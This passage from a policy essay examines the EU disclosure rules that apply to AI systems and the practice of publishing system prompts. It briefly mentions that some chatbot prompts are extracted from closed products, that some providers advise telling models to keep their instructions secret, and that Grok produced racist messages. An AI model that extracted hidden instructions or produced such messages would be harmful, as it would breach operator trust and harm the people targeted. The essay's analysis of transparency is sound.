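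| Rule | What people or organisations receive | Who owes it to whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Meaningful information about an automated decision | The company responsible, to the person concerned | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Measures to support AI literacy | Providers and deployers, to their staff and others who operate AI for them | 2 February 2025, in weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
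| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions, including a system's accuracy and known limits | Providers of high-risk systems, to deployers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Notice that they are dealing with AI | Providers, to people who interact with the system | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role in a decision | Deployers of certain high-risk systems, to the person affected | Formally 2 August 2026 |

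Article 4 originally required companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures that support it, but do not have to guarantee any particular level. The European Commission had proposed removing the duty altogether, but the European Parliament opposed this, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under either the original or the current version, the duty would cover a bank's employees but not its customers.

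Article 13 comes closest to what the doctor needs. It requires the provider to give deployers, such as the hospital, instructions that help them interpret the output, including, where appropriate, information on how well the system works for particular groups. The doctor would see this information only if the hospital passed it on. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where those rules already give equal protection, which could limit what Article 13 adds.

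The consulting firm EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert* explains that Article 50 requires a company to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. This helps someone who might mistake a customer-service chatbot for an employee, but not the tenant, who already knows she is using a chatbot. Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. These marks show that a text came from AI, but not whether it is true. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December to comply with the marking requirement, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

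Article 86 would help the loan applicant even if an employee made the final decision, as long as the employee acted on the output of a high-risk system. She could demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (RGPD, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC wants these explanations to enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which is also the standard the judges applied to the GDPR.

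Article 86 may be of little use to her before December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 86* shows that the article is in Chapter IX of the Act, and the Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III. But those parts include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when these rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On the wording of that exemption, a bank could therefore install a scoring system in 2027 and keep using it without owing her this explanation. The GDPR would still apply to purely automated refusals.

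### What companies publish

None of these articles requires companies to publish system prompts, but a few companies do. Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 prompts, of which only 32 came from official sources. Nine were Anthropic's, four were xAI's, 17 were templates that Microsoft offers to developers, and two came from software at the US Veterans' Administration. The rest came from public collections, mostly of prompts for single-purpose chatbots, such as one that teaches German to beginners. The figures therefore don't measure the share of all prompts that companies disclose.

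Anthropic's published prompts include at least one change that a user could easily have misunderstood. An earlier version allowed Claude to write fiction with sexual or violent themes within certain limits. Some months later, Anthropic told it not to write graphic sexual or violent fiction at all. A novelist who knew only that Claude had begun to refuse her scenes might have spent hours rewording her requests. Comparing the two versions would have shown her that her wording was probably not the problem.

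xAI's prompts changed faster. In July 2025, after its chatbot Grok had produced racist messages, xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Three days later it added a similar one, and three days after that it told Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of xAI or its owner, Elon Musk. Anyone could follow these edits because xAI had published them with their dates. They did not show in advance what Grok would write.

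A published prompt is also only part of what the model receives. A letting agency that builds a chatbot on Claude can add its own instructions, which will not appear on Anthropic's website. Neumann and colleagues found that some providers even recommend that such businesses tell the model to refuse to reveal these instructions.

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, university researchers rate developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. Average scores in the 2025 edition were lower than the year before, and companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. This information matters to researchers, regulators and people whose work may be in the training data. But a company could disclose its computing power and list its training documents without helping the tenant judge one answer, so a high score on the Index does not show that a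 company is transparent to users.

### Arguments against disclosure

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* that people can look inside a system without understanding it or being able to change it. They also warned that a company can hide an important fact by publishing it among thousands of trivial ones. These are good reasons not to call a system transparent just because its weights are public, and the European judges rejected bare formulas for much the same reason.

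The argument against transparency is less convincing when disclosure serves a definite purpose, because researchers can test whether the disclosure works. They could give refused loan applicants different explanations, plant an error in some of their records, and count how many people find it. An explanation that does not help anyone find the error has failed, however much it reveals. Ananny and Crawford's point about power is harder to answer. An applicant who finds the error gains little if nobody at the bank has to listen to her, so a right to an explanation is much more useful with a right to contest the decision.

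Too much information can also defeat its purpose. Anthropic's nine prompts average 11,714 characters, or about 2,000 words, which takes roughly eight minutes to read. Few users will read that much for one chatbot, and fewer will do it again after each update. Zhang and colleagues point out that more control over stored notes also demands more thought from users, who may grow tired of privacy choices and make them carelessly.

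A company can reduce this burden with a short summary, a link to the full text and a notice when something important changes. Publishing the full text is useful even if few people read it, because a journalist who finds an instruction to recommend the company's own products can tell everyone else. But only the user can see and correct stored notes, so those need the simplest display.

Companies often cite trade secrets to withhold information about automated decisions. Austrian law used to deny people access to such information, as a rule, if it would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. The firm must instead give the disputed information to a court or the data-protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. This is a sensible compromise because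 someone other than the firm decides whether the secret deserves protection.

Companies often fail to keep system prompts secret. Neumann and colleagues gathered 170 general-purpose prompts from five public collections, some from open-source software and others that people had extracted from closed products. A determined competitor can search these collections, but an ordinary user probably doesn't know they exist and can't be sure that an extracted prompt is complete or current. Withholding the official text may therefore hide it from users more effectively than from competitors.

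Another worry is that people will exploit what they learn. The harm depends on the rule. If a bank reveals that paying bills on time raises a score, some applicants will start to do so and become better borrowers. If it reveals that applying from an expensive phone raises the score, people can borrow a phone without becoming any more likely to repay. The bank has a reason to hide the second rule, but a refused applicant also has good reason to contest it.

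Some instructions do need to stay secret. A list of the exact phrases that trigger a chatbot's fraud check would help fraudsters avoid it. The company could publish the rest of the prompt, state that it has withheld a section on fraud, and let an auditor read that section. Users would at least know that something was missing and roughly what it was about.

Some philosophers think we demand more transparency from AI than from people. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that human decisions are often opaque too. A loan officer cannot describe what happened in her brain when she refused an application, and the reasons she gives may be rationalisations. We still accept an explanation that cites income and debts, so on this view it is unfair to demand an explanation of an AI's decision in terms of its network's weights.

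That seems right about the weights, but AI may still warrant stricter demands in other respects, because an error in a model can have wider effects. Suppose each of two banks wrongly refuses one in 20 good applicants. If their officers make unrelated mistakes, only one good applicant in 400 will be refused by both. If both banks use the same model with the same data, they will refuse the same one in 20, and going to the other bank will not help. We also know from long experience what kinds of mistakes people make when tired, biased or in a hurry, but we have much less experience with the mistakes of a new model.

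The law does contain a double standard. If a loan officer rejects an applicant without using an automated score, the applicant cannot invoke Article 15(1)(h) to learn why. But she has just as much need to contest the decision, so the double standard is a better reason to give her an explanation too than to withhold one from applicants rejected by an automated system.

### What can be disclosed now, and what has to wait

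Companies already have the following information or could produce it with the systems they run today:

- for a chatbot, the system prompt, the model version, a log of changes and the stored notes, with a remark wherever they have withheld something
- a way for users to correct or delete what the service has stored or inferred about them
- for an automated refusal, the data used and some changes that would have reversed it

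Other disclosures need better measurement, though no new insight into networks:

- error rates for particular subjects, countries or groups of patients, which someone would have to measure again for each version. To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, a company needs about 460 questions with verified answers. For 50 areas of law, that makes 23,000.
- how much a new system prompt changes the answers to a fixed set of questions
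- which disclosures actually help people find errors or contest decisions

The hardest disclosures depend on advances in interpretability, and nobody knows whether all of them are possible:

- the rule, if there is one, by which a network turned an applicant's data into a refusal
- how the tenant's chatbot used the note about Scotland, beyond whether deleting it changes the answer
- a warning about kinds of error that no test has yet covered
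- a method that a person could practise, where so far only the network can do the task
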